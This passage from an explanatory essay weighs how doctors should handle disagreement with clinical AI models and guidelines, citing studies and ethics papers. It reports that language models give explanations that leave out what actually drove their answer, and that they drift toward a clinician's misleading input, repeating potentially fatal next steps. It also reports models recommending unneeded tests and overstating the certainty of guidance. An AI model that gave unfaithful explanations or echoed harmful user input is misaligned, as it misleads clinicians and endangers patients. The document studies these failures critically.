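In Houston, Queen of Hearts and the millimetre criteria disagreed in 100 cases within two years, and angiography showed which was right in nearly all of them. A hospital could keep the same count and learn within months whether the model works on its own patients. For the woman with the score of 0.93, the catheter team would know within minutes of starting whether the artery was blocked.

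Late angiography is a less reliable check on the model's diagnosis. Many arteries that are closed when the patient has the ECG have reopened by the time of angiography, so an open artery the next morning does not prove that the model was wrong. Only about a tenth of the Swedish patients had angiography. Lindow and colleagues therefore also counted very high levels of troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, as evidence of an occlusion. A blocked artery confirms only the diagnosis, and trials such as DIFOCCULT-3 are needed to test whether patients benefit from an earlier procedure.

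MAARS predicts future events, so a single patient's outcome can hardly prove it wrong. In the hypothetical group, it flags 205 people, of whom 32 (16%) would have the fatal rhythm. Most of those flagged would not, so it would be no surprise to find any one of them alive and well after five years. Checking the model means following hundreds of people for years and counting the few who die. By then, treatment may have changed and the developers may have replaced the model.

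The implant also changes what doctors can observe. Suppose MAARS flags a man, he gets a defibrillator, and it shocks him three years later. The shock may have saved his life or ended a fast rhythm that would have stopped by itself. If researchers count every shock as a death prevented, they will overestimate how often the model is right. Researchers would learn most from patients whom the guideline and the model classify differently and who go without a device, but a doctor who takes either warning seriously will be reluctant to leave them unprotected.

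## Language models that depart from guidelines and give reasons

Queen of Hearts gives the doctor a score and the vasopressin rule gives her an instruction, both without reasons. A language model readily gives reasons. If the doctor treating the man with the kidney infection types his record into a chatbot and asks how much fluid to give, it might recommend half a litre followed by a vasopressor. It might acknowledge that the sepsis guideline suggests 2.1 litres, explain that a heart scan from two years ago showed weak pumping, and cite a trial. These look like the reasons that the hospital's software did not give.

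However, a language model generates its explanation the same way it generates its recommendation. It produces text in tokens, each a word or part of one. At every step, a large neural network uses all the text so far to calculate a probability for each possible next token, and the program picks one. This process is as opaque as the networks that read heart tracings, and nothing in it requires the explanation to describe the calculation behind the recommendation.

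### Whether the stated reason produced the answer

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer, whether or not it is good medicine. The chatbot's point about the weak heart could be correct and relevant even if the model would have recommended the same half litre without the scan.

If a model gives its recommendation before its reasons, the written reasons cannot have influenced the recommendation, although the same considerations may have affected the computation that produced it. Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and this text can influence the answer because every later token depends on it. But the answer also depends directly on the doctor's question, so the written reasoning may leave out the part of the question that most influenced the answer.

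One way to test whether a model's explanations are faithful is to change a single detail and ask again. Suppose the model recommends 2.1 litres in 18 of 20 runs, but in only 5 of 20 after someone adds a line stating that the senior consultant would give half a litre. The consultant's opinion has changed the advice, so if the new explanations discuss the heart and the lactate but never mention the consultant, they are unfaithful. A doctor who reads only one explanation cannot detect this.

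In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models, in 21 configurations, 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, all with a known final diagnosis. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list and an instruction to do its own analysis. The expert version of the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version omitted it and proposed next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest.

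The models' answers moved towards the clinician's despite the instruction. In the typical model, the share of runs in which at least three next steps matched the expert's rose from 20.3% to 53.8%. The models also listed the correct diagnosis more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points, although they could have copied it from the clinician. The misleading version is better evidence of influence because it offered no correct diagnosis to copy. It reduced how often the models listed the correct diagnosis by an average of 5.4 points, and the fall was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 configurations. The rate fell by 29.8 points for the older GPT-4o and did not fall for Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning.

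Clinicians graded the misleading next steps by potential harm, and the models repeated an average of 32.1% of those that could have led to death. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of them, while Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning repeated 11.1%. Lopez and colleagues reduced the average to 5.3% by running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This filter could also remove a good suggestion that a model makes only occasionally.

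These figures measure how far the advice moved, not how often the explanations credited the clinician. But Lopez and colleagues warn that doctors may find the influence hard to detect, because borrowed content can look like independent reasoning. If a doctor tells the chatbot that she is worried about fluid on the lungs and it recommends half a litre, it may be repeating her own opinion with citations added. She would learn more by asking before she says what she thinks. When the researchers told models that the clinician was unsure, all three they tested this way regained the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input.

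Longer written reasoning protected models unevenly against misleading input. Such input lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points when the model answered without intermediate reasoning, and by between 1.7 and 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent pattern as its reasoning budget grew.

### When the models advise tests that patients don't need

If a model's stated reasons don't reliably show how it reached its advice, it becomes more important to know how often that advice departs from guidelines. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested this in a 2026 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They used 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, an international campaign against tests and treatments that seldom help. According to UA.News' *Study in Israel*, the researchers wrote 15 scenarios for each recommendation, ten in which a doctor should withhold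 the intervention and five in which it was justified. For example, a young man whose back hurts after moving furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman with a history of breast cancer and new back pain at night may need one.

Six models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered all 225 scenarios three times, which gave 4,050 responses. They recommended unneeded care in 5.4% of the responses where they should have advised against it, and advised against needed care in 0.6% of the others. The averages conceal how concentrated the errors were. The counts below follow from the design and the published percentages:

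| Unneeded intervention | Responses | Models recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound of a small thyroid nodule | 180 | 77 (42.8%) |
| Electrocardiogram | 180 | 51 (28.3%) |
| The other 13 interventions | 2,340 | 18 (0.8%) |
| All | 2,700 | 146 (5.4%) |

Nearly nine in ten of the errors therefore came from two topics. The thyroid nodules were lumps that a doctor had found by chance. *ИИ-модели проверили на медицинских рекомендациях* (2026), a Russian account of the study, reports that the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology disagree about examining nodules smaller than 1 cm. Some of the 77 "errors" may therefore contradict one organization's guidance but follow the other's. The ECG result is also debatable, because UA.News reports that the models mostly proposed the test for patients with palpitations, who may not be the low-risk patients the recommendation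 was meant for.

On identical cases, the six models' rates of unnecessary testing also ranged from below 10% to 80%, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*. Yet Ariel told ynet's *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* that a model rarely changed its recommendation when the researchers repeated the question. A patient who asks the same chatbot three times will probably get the same advice each time and may take this as confirmation, although another company's chatbot might have advised the opposite. If she asks why she needs the ultrasound, the model can cite a professional body that supports it. She can look up the citation, but she can't learn from it why this model follows that body when another model doesn't.

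The low error rate elsewhere is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Ariel said the team worded the scenarios to make it clear when no intervention was needed. The researchers asked only single questions, in English, and another AI system graded the answers before doctors checked them. They did not test what happens when a worried patient insists on a scan. Laban expects that to be hard because language models tend to adapt to the person they are talking to, and the results from misleading clinicians suggest his concern is justified.

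Models also seem less restrained when nobody asks about a particular test. TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* describes a study in *NEJM AI* in which 20 language models wrote care plans from 200 real outpatient and emergency notes. Their plans cost an average of $314 per visit at Medicare rates, compared with $97 for the physicians' plans. The physicians had ordered no diagnostic tests in 66.5% of cases, and the models added tests in 45% to 79% of those cases. Asking the models to be careful with money lowered the cost, but not to the physicians' level. Nearly a fifth of the models' plans followed guidelines and included something the physician had left out, so not all of the extra care was waste.

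Each Choosing Wisely scenario concerned one intervention, so a model only had to decide whether that intervention was justified. A model asked for a whole plan has many chances to add interventions, and each one is easy to defend in a sentence. A doctor who reads the plan may find each test reasonable on its own, even if the plan includes far more than the patient needs.

### When the software follows the guideline and the doctor doesn't

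In *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations* (2025), Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues studied 461 video visits with real patients at Cedars-Sinai, a hospital group in Los Angeles. The patients had respiratory, urinary, vaginal, eye or dental symptoms. Software from K Health interviewed each patient by structured chat, read the medical record, and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. The software combined several trained classifiers with rules taken from guidelines. It was not a language model, and it didn't argue for its advice.

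The software and the physician agreed fully in 262 visits. Four experienced physicians then reviewed all the other visits and a sample of these 262, scoring the software's advice and the physician's decisions on a scale from "optimal" to "potentially harmful". After weighting for the sampling, the reviewers rated the software's advice optimal in 77.1% of visits and the physicians' decisions optimal in 67.1%. They preferred the software in 20.8% of visits and the physician in 11.3%, and scored them equally in the rest.

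When the software did better, the physician had often treated the patient without ordering the appropriate tests or departed from guidelines, for instance by prescribing antibiotics for a viral infection. About two thirds of the software's net lead came from urinary complaints, which made up only a fifth of the visits. The physicians were better at avoiding unnecessary trips to the emergency department and at responding when patients changed their account of their symptoms. A patient might deny breathlessness in the chat and then mention it on video, after the software had made its recommendation. Some diagnoses also depended on seeing the patient.

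The rating scale defined optimal management partly as following guidelines, which favours software with guideline rules built into it, although the reviewers could allow for a patient's circumstances. The reviewers also knew which advice came from the software. K Health paid for the study, and its employees helped extract and analyse the data and score the cases. Researchers from Tel Aviv University and Cedars-Sinai designed the study and led the interpretation. More than half of the visits with disagreement needed a third reviewer, and nobody followed the patients to see how they fared.

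The sample also favored the software. Zeltzer and colleagues chose symptoms on which it had previously done well, and excluded 133 visits in which it had given no advice because its confidence about the case's urgency was too low. The recommendations were visible only if physicians scrolled down, so the study can't show how many physicians read the advice and rejected it.

In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), nine primary care physicians wrote management plans for 200 invented patients, before and after reviewing recommendations from a language model. The share of plans that followed the reference guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. Most of the improvement came from physicians adding things they had left out.

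The reference was BMJ Best Practice, a clinical handbook that summarises guidelines and evidence. One of Google's Gemini models turned the handbook into patient scenarios with marking criteria. Another graded the plans on a four-point scale, and only the top score counted as adherent. All but one of the researchers work at Google. They calibrated the grader against physicians' ratings and checked whether longer answers affected its scores. These checks partly address the concern that a Google model was grading work that Google's own technology helped to produce.

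A harder problem is that the study took each scenario from the same guidance that supplied the correct answer. A model that followed the handbook mechanically would therefore score higher than a physician who departed from it for a good reason. Bergamaschi and colleagues accept that doctors often have sound reasons to depart from standard care, such as a patient's preferences or several illnesses at once. The study supports the claim that a language model can remind doctors what a guideline contains. But it can't show whether the model can identify a patient for whom the guideline is wrong, which is the question in the case of the man and his half litre of fluid.

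### Certainty and age of the evidence

Even when a model's advice matches a guideline, its wording can misrepresent how firmly the panel made the recommendation. *Risk of Guideline Overselling and Certainty Inflation in GPT-5 Responses*, a study of four European guidelines on the bowel, raises the concern that a model may turn a weak recommendation into definite advice. For example, a model might change the sepsis panel's "we suggest" for fluid to "he needs 2.1 litres", and a doctor with good reason to give less would then seem to be breaking a rule.

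Language models can also err by being too indefinite. *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries* (Johnson and Gaissmaier, 2026) compared the output of 35 models with all 142 available recommendations from the US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel that advises on screening and prevention. The models departed from the recommendations mainly by avoiding definite statements, and newer models did so less. Whether an answer sounds definite or hedged, its tone is a poor guide to the certainty of the evidence, and the doctor has to look up the panel's own rating.

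The model may also have learned advice that a panel has since withdrawn. Developers often try to address this with retrieval. A program searches a collection of documents for passages that resemble the question and adds them to the model's prompt. But a passage can closely resemble the question and still be out of date. The sepsis panel reversed its 2021 advice on albumin in 2026, and a sentence that suggests albumin differs by only a word from one that suggests against it. If a collection has 40 papers that repeat the old advice and three that report the new advice, and all 43 match the question equally well, about nine of every ten papers the program picks will be out of date. The model could then argue for albumin and cite real papers in support.

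Filtering documents by date does not reliably remove old advice, because a recent document can repeat it, as the German sepsis guideline does. A strict filter would also remove older trials that are still relevant, such as VASST.

In tests by Bergamaschi and colleagues, searching the web helped more than it hurt, raising the models' adherence to recently updated guidance by 4.6 percentage points. The models still did much worse than when the researchers gave them the relevant guideline. They also followed condensed excerpts better than full handbook chapters. Bergamaschi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model may stick to what it learned in training when the retrieved text contradicts it, or follow retrieved text that is wrong.

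A search can also find evidence newer than the guideline, such as the trial of capillary refill time that the 2026 sepsis edition does not include. If a model cited this trial to support relying on refill time more than the panel advised, it would depart from the guideline for a reason the doctor could look up and assess.

### Checking a written argument

The doctor can check most of the chatbot's argument for giving half a litre of fluid. She can look up the trial to confirm that it exists, that its findings match the chatbot's description, and that it included patients with both sepsis and a weak heart. She can also check whether a later trial or guideline has superseded it. The earlier scan is in the man's record, and a new ultrasound would show how his heart is pumping now. If it is pumping strongly, the argument fails.

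The inference takes more judgement. Even if the trial is real and the heart is weak, it doesn't follow that half a litre is better than one litre, especially if the trial compared two much larger volumes. A cardiologist and an intensive care doctor might disagree about the inference, but both could examine it.

If the argument passes these checks, the doctor can act on it even if it had no influence on the model's recommendation, just as she can accept a colleague's good reason without knowing whether he thought of it afterwards. If it fails, the recommendation is unexplained, and her only reason to trust it is the model's record on similar patients. She cannot tell from the text whether the weak heart influenced the recommendation, so she doesn't know whether the model would recommend more fluid for a patient with a healthy heart.

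She can ask the chatbot to make the best case for 2.1 litres. If that argument is equally persuasive and its citations equally genuine, the chatbot's ability to argue for half a litre is little evidence that half a litre is right.

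## Why accuracy figures alone do not settle a disagreement

Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until they find the fact or inference on which they differ, and then check it. If a colleague told the doctor to give the man with the kidney infection only half a litre of fluid because his heart was weak, they could check his heart with a new ultrasound, as she could to test the chatbot's argument. If the two doctors agree on all the facts and differ only over how much risk of fluid on the lungs is acceptable, they at least know what to ask the patient.

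*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) describes second opinions in medicine as exchanges of reasons. Two doctors with similar training and the same evidence are peers, so each has grounds to become less confident when they disagree. The doctor in charge still makes the final decision, but she has to justify dismissing her colleague's view. She can do this because both doctors based their opinions on reasons that the other can challenge.

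The hospital's software gives no reasons, so the doctor doesn't know what to check. She can still repeat the ultrasound, but finding a strong heart wouldn't show that the model was wrong, because the model may have used other information. She can judge it only by how often it has been right about other patients.

### What the model's record implies

Suppose that a decision has two options and exactly one of them is right. Let m be the share of patients for whom the model picks the right option, c the share for whom the doctor does, and d the share for whom they differ. Whenever they differ, one is right and the other is wrong. So d is the share that only the model gets right plus the share that only the doctor gets right. The patients whom both get right cancel out of m − c, which leaves the first of these shares minus the second. The share that only the model gets right is therefore (d +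 m − c)/2, and dividing by d gives:

P(model right, given that the two differ) = 1/2 + (m − c) / (2d)

For a conflict with a guideline, c is the guideline's accuracy instead of the doctor's. The table applies the formula to 100 invented patients, with a model that is right about 90 of them and a doctor who is right about 80:

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 79 |
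| Only the model right | 18 | 11 |
| Only the doctor right | 8 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 9 |
| Patients over whom they differ | 26 | 12 |
| Model right when they differ | 69% | 92% |
| Both right when they agree | 97% | 90% |

A study that reported only the two accuracies would look the same in either case. If we know only that the accuracies are 90% and 80%, the chance that the model is right about a disputed patient could be anywhere from 67% to 100%.

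Mishra makes a similar point without the formula. He calls a model strictly superior to a doctor if it is right about every patient she is right about, and about some others too. She has never been right when the two disagreed, so he thinks she should defer to it completely. He thinks she should defer only partly to a model that misses some patients she would have caught, even if it is more accurate overall, though he allows that a large enough lead in accuracy could outweigh those misses. For the doctor who is right 80% of the time, a strictly superior model with an accuracy of 85% would be right in every disagreement, while the 90% model with independent errors would be right in 69%. Mishra wants developers to report how past disagreements turned out, as the Houston study of Queen of Hearts did, finding the model right in 82 of 100.

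The table also puts an upper limit on how much the model's reasons could help. If the doctor always follows the model, she gets 90 patients right. If the model's reasons allowed her to recognise every disagreement in which she was right, she would get 98 right with independent errors, but only 91 with mostly shared errors. When errors are mostly shared, she therefore loses very little by deferring to a model she can't understand.

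A model that is more accurate than its user must sometimes contradict them. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions*, call this a paradox because physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer. The rate of disagreement can't be smaller than the difference in accuracy, so a model that is ten percentage points more accurate than a doctor must disagree with her about at least ten patients in every hundred. Its advice can correct her decisions only when they disagree. Marwaha and colleagues conclude that accurate recommendations are not enough, and suggest structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms interact.

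### Why the figure may not fit the patient

The formula averages over every kind of disagreement, so it can mislead a doctor who faces one particular kind. In the Swedish study of Queen of Hearts, the published counts imply that the model classified 98.1% of patients correctly, that the millimetre criteria classified 96.5% correctly, and that the two disagreed on 3.2%. The formula gives a 75% chance that the model is right when they disagree. But the model was right about nearly all the patients whom only the criteria flagged, and about just 43% of those whom only the model flagged, such as the 68-year-old woman.

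That 43% was enough to justify an urgent call, so the doctor may have good reason to act on the model's output even when it is probably wrong. Overall accuracy counts a missed blockage and an unnecessary call as equally bad, and it is a poor guide for rare conditions. Only 1.9% of the patients in the Swedish study had an occlusion, so a rule that never flagged anybody would also have been 98.1% accurate.

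Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the doctor is more accurate than the model. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a weak heart. The model is correct for 72 of these patients and 828 of the other 900, while the doctor is correct for 89 and 711. Their overall accuracies are still 90% and 80%. But if they disagree on 31 of the patients with weak hearts, the model is correct for only seven of them, or 23%. The doctor could at least inspect how a readable model handles heart function, but with an opaque model, somebody has to suspect a problem in this group in advance and have enough patients in it to test the suspicion.

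A model's lead over clinicians may also depend on whom the researchers compared it with. Mishra cites a meta-analysis in which imaging models tested on new patients detected 88.6% of disease and clinicians 79.4%. In studies that tested both on the same patients, the figures were 85.7% and 79.4%. Comparing only the best model and the best human result from each study gave 87.0% and 86.4%. With that 0.6-point lead, if the best model and the best clinicians disagreed on 10% of the patients with disease, the model would be right in only 53% of those disagreements.

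Many decisions have more than two options, so a doctor and a model can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose the doctor and the model with mostly shared errors keep the same accuracies and still differ over 12 patients, but both are wrong about two of them. The model is then right about ten of the 12, or 83% instead of 92%.

These calculations all assume that someone eventually learns the right answer. Doctors can learn whether an artery was blocked, but not how much fluid a particular patient needed. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) note in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that accuracy is less applicable to treatment recommendations than to diagnoses.

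If researchers score a model's treatment advice by how often it matches a guideline, the guideline is 100% accurate by definition, and the model counts as wrong whenever the two disagree.

### Deferring, overruling and asking a colleague

Bjerring and Busch argued in 2021 that a doctor who fulfils her duty to believe what the best evidence supports will align her verdict with that of an AI system whose record is better than hers. They thought this would violate central principles of patient-centred care, so they did not recommend it as good medicine. As Pozzi and colleagues read them, a doctor's practical know-how can sometimes excuse her for departing from the model's advice, but she has to justify doing so.

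The invented patients provide the best argument for deferring to the model. The doctor alone is right about 80 of them, and she would be right about 90 if she always followed the model. To do better than that by sometimes overruling it on a hunch, she would have to be right more than half the times she overruled it. So far, she has been right about either eight out of 26 disputed patients or one out of 12.

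*On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare* (Grote and Berens, 2020) describes a hypothetical case in which a dermatologist and an algorithm classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. Deferring to the algorithm seems reasonable to Grote and Berens because it has probably learned from several expert clinicians. But they also think it is hard to decide how much weight its output deserves without knowing how the algorithm produced it. They mainly argue that such algorithms involve trade-offs and don't straightforwardly improve decisions.

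Pozzi and colleagues object that published claims of superior AI are often inflated. They add that a doctor has to answer to the patient for the decision and has information the model lacks, such as how the patient describes the illness. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, an article on English law, also argues that statistical superiority alone can't create a duty to adopt AI. In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, an interview study on detecting melanoma, some clinicians compared the AI's second opinion to that of a more expert colleague, some to a peer's and some to a less expert colleague's.

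A doctor who thinks in probabilities can also defer partly. Mishra discusses the equal weight view, under which the doctor averages her own estimate with a peer's. If she puts the chance of a disease at 30% and the model's estimate is 70%, she moves to 50%. She can instead treat the model's output like a laboratory test result and apply Bayes' theorem. If the model detects 75% of cases and correctly clears 75% of healthy patients, a positive output raises her estimate from 30% to 56%.

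Mishra objects that this second method gives 56% whether the doctor is right 70% or 90% of the time. A Bayesian could answer that the better doctor's estimate of 30% already reflects her skill. But the model's 75% accuracy is an average over all patients, and the calculation needs its performance among patients for whom a doctor like her would have said 30%, which hardly any studies report.

The opposite policy lets the clinician overrule the software. Pozzi and colleagues find that guidance from the American Medical Association, the World Health Organization and others gives clinicians this power. The argument for it is that the clinician is responsible for the patient and has seen him. For example, a doctor would have been right to ignore the pneumonia model's low risk score for an asthmatic and admit him.

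The guidance says that a clinician may overrule the model, but not when she should. If she does so every time, she gets 80 patients right, the same as without the software. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger of overruling with a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, which seriously injured five people after a human overruled a computerised safety system. They admit that they lack similar cases from medicine and say that researchers have largely neglected the question.

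Kempt and Nagel propose a third policy, which they call the rule of disagreement. If the AI's diagnosis contradicts that of the physician in charge, a second physician must give an opinion. Without the rule, the physician in charge must either accept a diagnosis that she can't confirm or reject it without being able to say what is wrong with it. A second physician can exchange reasons with her and makes it clear who is responsible. The rule also limits the extra work, since the hospital needs a second physician only for the disputed patients, who number 26 or 12 out of 100 in the example.

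An automated second opinion works only if the doctor makes her own diagnosis before she sees the software's. Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, concede that a physician might look at the machine's diagnosis first and fit her own to it. To prevent this, they suggest software that only responds to a diagnosis the physician has already made, along with an appeal to professional ethics.

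The value of a second opinion depends on how independent the second doctor is. The model with independent errors is right in 69% of disagreements with the first doctor. If the second doctor is also right 80% of the time, and her errors are independent of the other two, the chance that the model is right drops to 36% when she sides with the first doctor and rises to 90% when she sides with the model. But if she always makes the same mistakes as the first doctor, perhaps because they trained together, the chance stays at 69%. The two doctors may then wrongly treat their agreement as extra evidence against the model.

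The rule requires a second opinion when the doctor and the AI disagree, but not when they agree. Jongsma and Sand questioned this difference in the burden of proof in a reply to Kempt and Nagel. With Pozzi, they also point out that a doctor and an AI can agree for different reasons and both be wrong. In the example with mostly shared errors, the doctor and the AI are both wrong about nine patients, none of whom would get a second opinion under the rule. Having a second doctor check a random sample of agreements would catch some of these errors, but it would take up that doctor's time.

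### A small clot in the lung

Pozzi and colleagues test the three policies on an invented case. A 75-year-old arrives in an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The patient has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding from the gut. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Untreated, the condition kills up to 30% of patients, but this clot is small and in a minor branch. Anticoagulants (blood thinners) stop clots from growing but can cause serious bleeding. Clots like this one may not always need treatment, and the guidelines leave the choice to the physician.

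In the hypothetical case, the software PE-TER recommends a full dose of anticoagulants, while Dr Parker wants to give no drug and monitor the patient closely. The patient is stable and has told her about bad experiences with anticoagulants. PE-TER has been in routine use for more than five years and performs about as well as clinicians. The guidelines don't determine which option is right, so PE-TER's recommendation conflicts with Dr Parker's judgment but not with a guideline.

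If Parker defers, the patient gets the full dose despite the earlier bleeding. The software's record doesn't support this choice. When the model and the doctor are equally accurate, m − c is zero and the formula gives 50%, however often they differ. If she overrules the software, she respects the patient's worry but may dismiss a real warning that this clot is dangerous.

A second doctor could examine the patient and discuss the bleeding risk with Parker. Pozzi and colleagues object that this would delay urgent treatment, and that the second doctor might suggest yet another treatment. Delay matters less in their example than they suggest, because the patient is stable and Parker plans to wait and watch. It would matter more for the man with the kidney infection, whose blood pressure is already low. The objection about a third suggestion is also weak, because Parker should want to hear about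 a better option if one exists.

Pozzi and colleagues instead want Parker to work out what kind of disagreement she has with the software. The software may lack evidence that she has, such as the patient's appearance and worries, or she may have missed something on the scan. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, for instance by setting different limits on acceptable bleeding risk. Or the recommendations may reflect different priorities. Both are cautious, but the software's is meant to prevent clots and Parker's is meant to prevent bleeding.

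Each kind of disagreement calls for a different response. If evidence is missing, Parker can collect it or repeat a test. If the dispute is about how much bleeding risk to accept for protection against clots, another scan won't help, and the patient's preference should count heavily. Pozzi and colleagues also think she should tell the patient about the clot even if she doesn't treat it. They reject a standard protocol for all disagreements, and argue that an unresolved disagreement can be useful because it reveals real uncertainty.

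This is more realistic than a rule that always favours one side. But Parker needs to know why the software recommended the full dose before she can tell what kind of disagreement she has, and the software doesn't explain its recommendation. In the invented case, Pozzi and colleagues suppose that PE-TER compared the patient with others who were stable and "overall healthy", although this patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If it did, Parker has an excellent reason to discount its advice, but she couldn't learn that from the words "full dose". Pozzi and colleagues recognise that opacity complicates the kind of deliberation they recommend and gets worse as a system takes in more types of evidence.

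Parker can investigate part of the disagreement without an explanation. The developer can tell her which inputs the software takes, and if the patient's preferences are not among them, she knows the software couldn't have used them. She can also check whether the previous bleeding is in the record. But if the software did receive the bleeding history, she can't tell whether it gave that history too little weight or correctly treated the clot as the greater danger.

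Pozzi and colleagues suggest that Parker might choose a short course of anticoagulants, a compromise that takes the software's advice into account without following it. Averaging two probabilities is sensible when neither deserves more trust, but the midpoint between two treatments can be worse than either. If the clot is harmless, the short course exposes the patient to a risk of bleeding for no benefit, and if it is dangerous, the short course may not be enough. The same problem arises for the man with the kidney infection, for whom the midpoint is 1.3 litres. Lying between the two recommendations doesn't make the short course right for this patient, so Parker would need a separate reason to choose it.

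### Whether tested reliability is enough

Some philosophers think the demand for reasons is itself mistaken. In *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. The most cited opponent of the requirement was Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine often doesn't know how diseases and treatments work. In his view, rigorous testing is frequently a better guide than the theories meant to explain the results, and preferring a less accurate tool because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk. Guideline panels take a similar approach. The sepsis panel rated vasopressin on its trial results rather than on the biological case for replacing a missing hormone.

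Durán and Jongsma defended a related position in 2021. As Pozzi and colleagues describe it, indicators of a system's reliability can justify a doctor in believing its output, even if no one can see inside the system. Jongsma also co-wrote the pulmonary embolism case with two others. The two positions are compatible, because Parker could have good grounds to believe an estimate of the clot's danger and still decide that the patient's fear of bleeding matters more.

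Defenders of opaque models often compare them with magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which doctors rely on every day even though few could explain how a scanner turns radio signals into a picture of the brain. The comparison counts against the view that doctors must personally understand all their tools. But physicists understand how the scanner forms an image and which faults produce misleading shadows, whereas nobody can give a comparable account of a large neural network. Two radiologists can also examine a scan and argue about what it shows, but a model that recommends half a litre of fluid gives doctors only a conclusion, without evidence they can examine.

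Drugs are a closer comparison to opaque AI, because doctors prescribe paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and many antidepressants without fully knowing how they work. The usual example is lithium, which stabilises mood. Blackman and Veerapen quote a critic who objects that a doctor prescribing lithium knows the factors in her own decision, even if she doesn't know how the drug acts. For example, she might decide against it if the patient's age or ethnicity were rare in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can compare her patient with a model's training data in the same way. She can if the developer publishes a description of the data, but she will compare only the characteristics she thinks of, and the model may depend on others.

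In their review, Blackman and Veerapen also discuss the objection that drug trial results often carry over to other hospitals, while a model's performance can collapse when conditions change. A model for diabetic eye disease had outperformed expert ophthalmologists during its training, but it couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. Blackman and Veerapen attribute this to the model and its data rather than its opacity, and note that an explainable model could fail in the same way. They are probably right about this example, where staff could see that the model had returned no grade. If it had returned a confident but wrong grade, a readable account of its reasoning might have helped someone notice the error.

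The comparison with drugs also gives clinical models less support than its defenders need. Doctors trust lithium because trials showed that patients did better with it than without it, but most of the evidence for clinical models shows only that their outputs matched the right answers in old records. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that diagnostic accuracy is far from enough to improve health, partly because people respond differently to an algorithm's output than to their own judgement. If a randomised trial showed that more patients with sepsis survived when the fluid software was used in their care, London's argument would fully apply, and the doctor would have a strong reason to follow the software's advice even if nobody could explain it.

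A model's accuracy in testing is a reason to trust its outputs in general, and a colleague can check it. But that reason is the same for every patient who gets a given output, so a doctor can't use it to determine whether a particular man with a kidney infection is one of the patients the model is wrong about.

Another objection to relying on tested reliability is that doctors owe patients an explanation, however reliable the model is. A doctor can help a patient accept a frightening diagnosis by explaining how she reached it. Patients are more likely to continue a treatment with unpleasant side effects if they understand why the doctor chose it. Patients choosing between treatments need to know the reasons for each. A doctor who can only say that the software is usually right can't meet these needs well.

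A doctor can answer part of the objection without knowing how the model works. For a patient with a suspected blocked artery, she can explain the 43% chance, the danger of waiting and the risks of the procedure. She can't explain what the network detected in the heart tracing, but most patients would probably care more about the risks. Software that recommends treatment, such as the fluid software, is harder to explain because the patient wants to know why he should have this treatment instead of the usual one, and the doctor doesn't know either.

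People who accept this objection may still allow opaque models when a patient is in such danger that the possible benefit outweighs the loss of an explanation, or when the doctor uses the model like a spellchecker and acts only on what she can confirm herself. The second approach works for Queen of Hearts, because the doctor can follow up a warning with an ultrasound. It would rule out following the advice to give half a litre, because she can't confirm it, even if the model had detected something in the man's record that she and the guideline panel had missed.

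## What explanation methods show and what they leave out

Developers often respond to complaints about opacity by adding an explanation method, a technique that produces an account of a model's output. The screen might then list "lactate, age, earlier heart scan", with a number beside each, under the advice to give the man with the kidney infection half a litre of fluid. The doctor still has to decide whether to follow that advice.

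She needs to know whether the model used a fact that the guideline leaves out, such as the heart scan, and if so, whether that fact is causal. A weak heart may make extra fluid harmful, or it may only have been correlated with something else in the old records. She also needs to know whether the training data included patients like this man, because otherwise the advice is an extrapolation. The common explanation methods compute different things, and none provides all of this information.

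### Shapley values

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for one output. The best-known version comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how players who earn money together should divide it when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. His solution was to imagine the players joining one at a time, note how much the total changes as each one joins, and average over every possible order. SHAP, the software that ranked the inputs of the vasopressin rule, treats the inputs as players and the model's output as the money. For input i out of n inputs, the Shapley value is:

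φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the set. The term v(S) is the model's output when it has only the inputs in S. The factorials give the proportion of orders in which exactly those inputs come before i.

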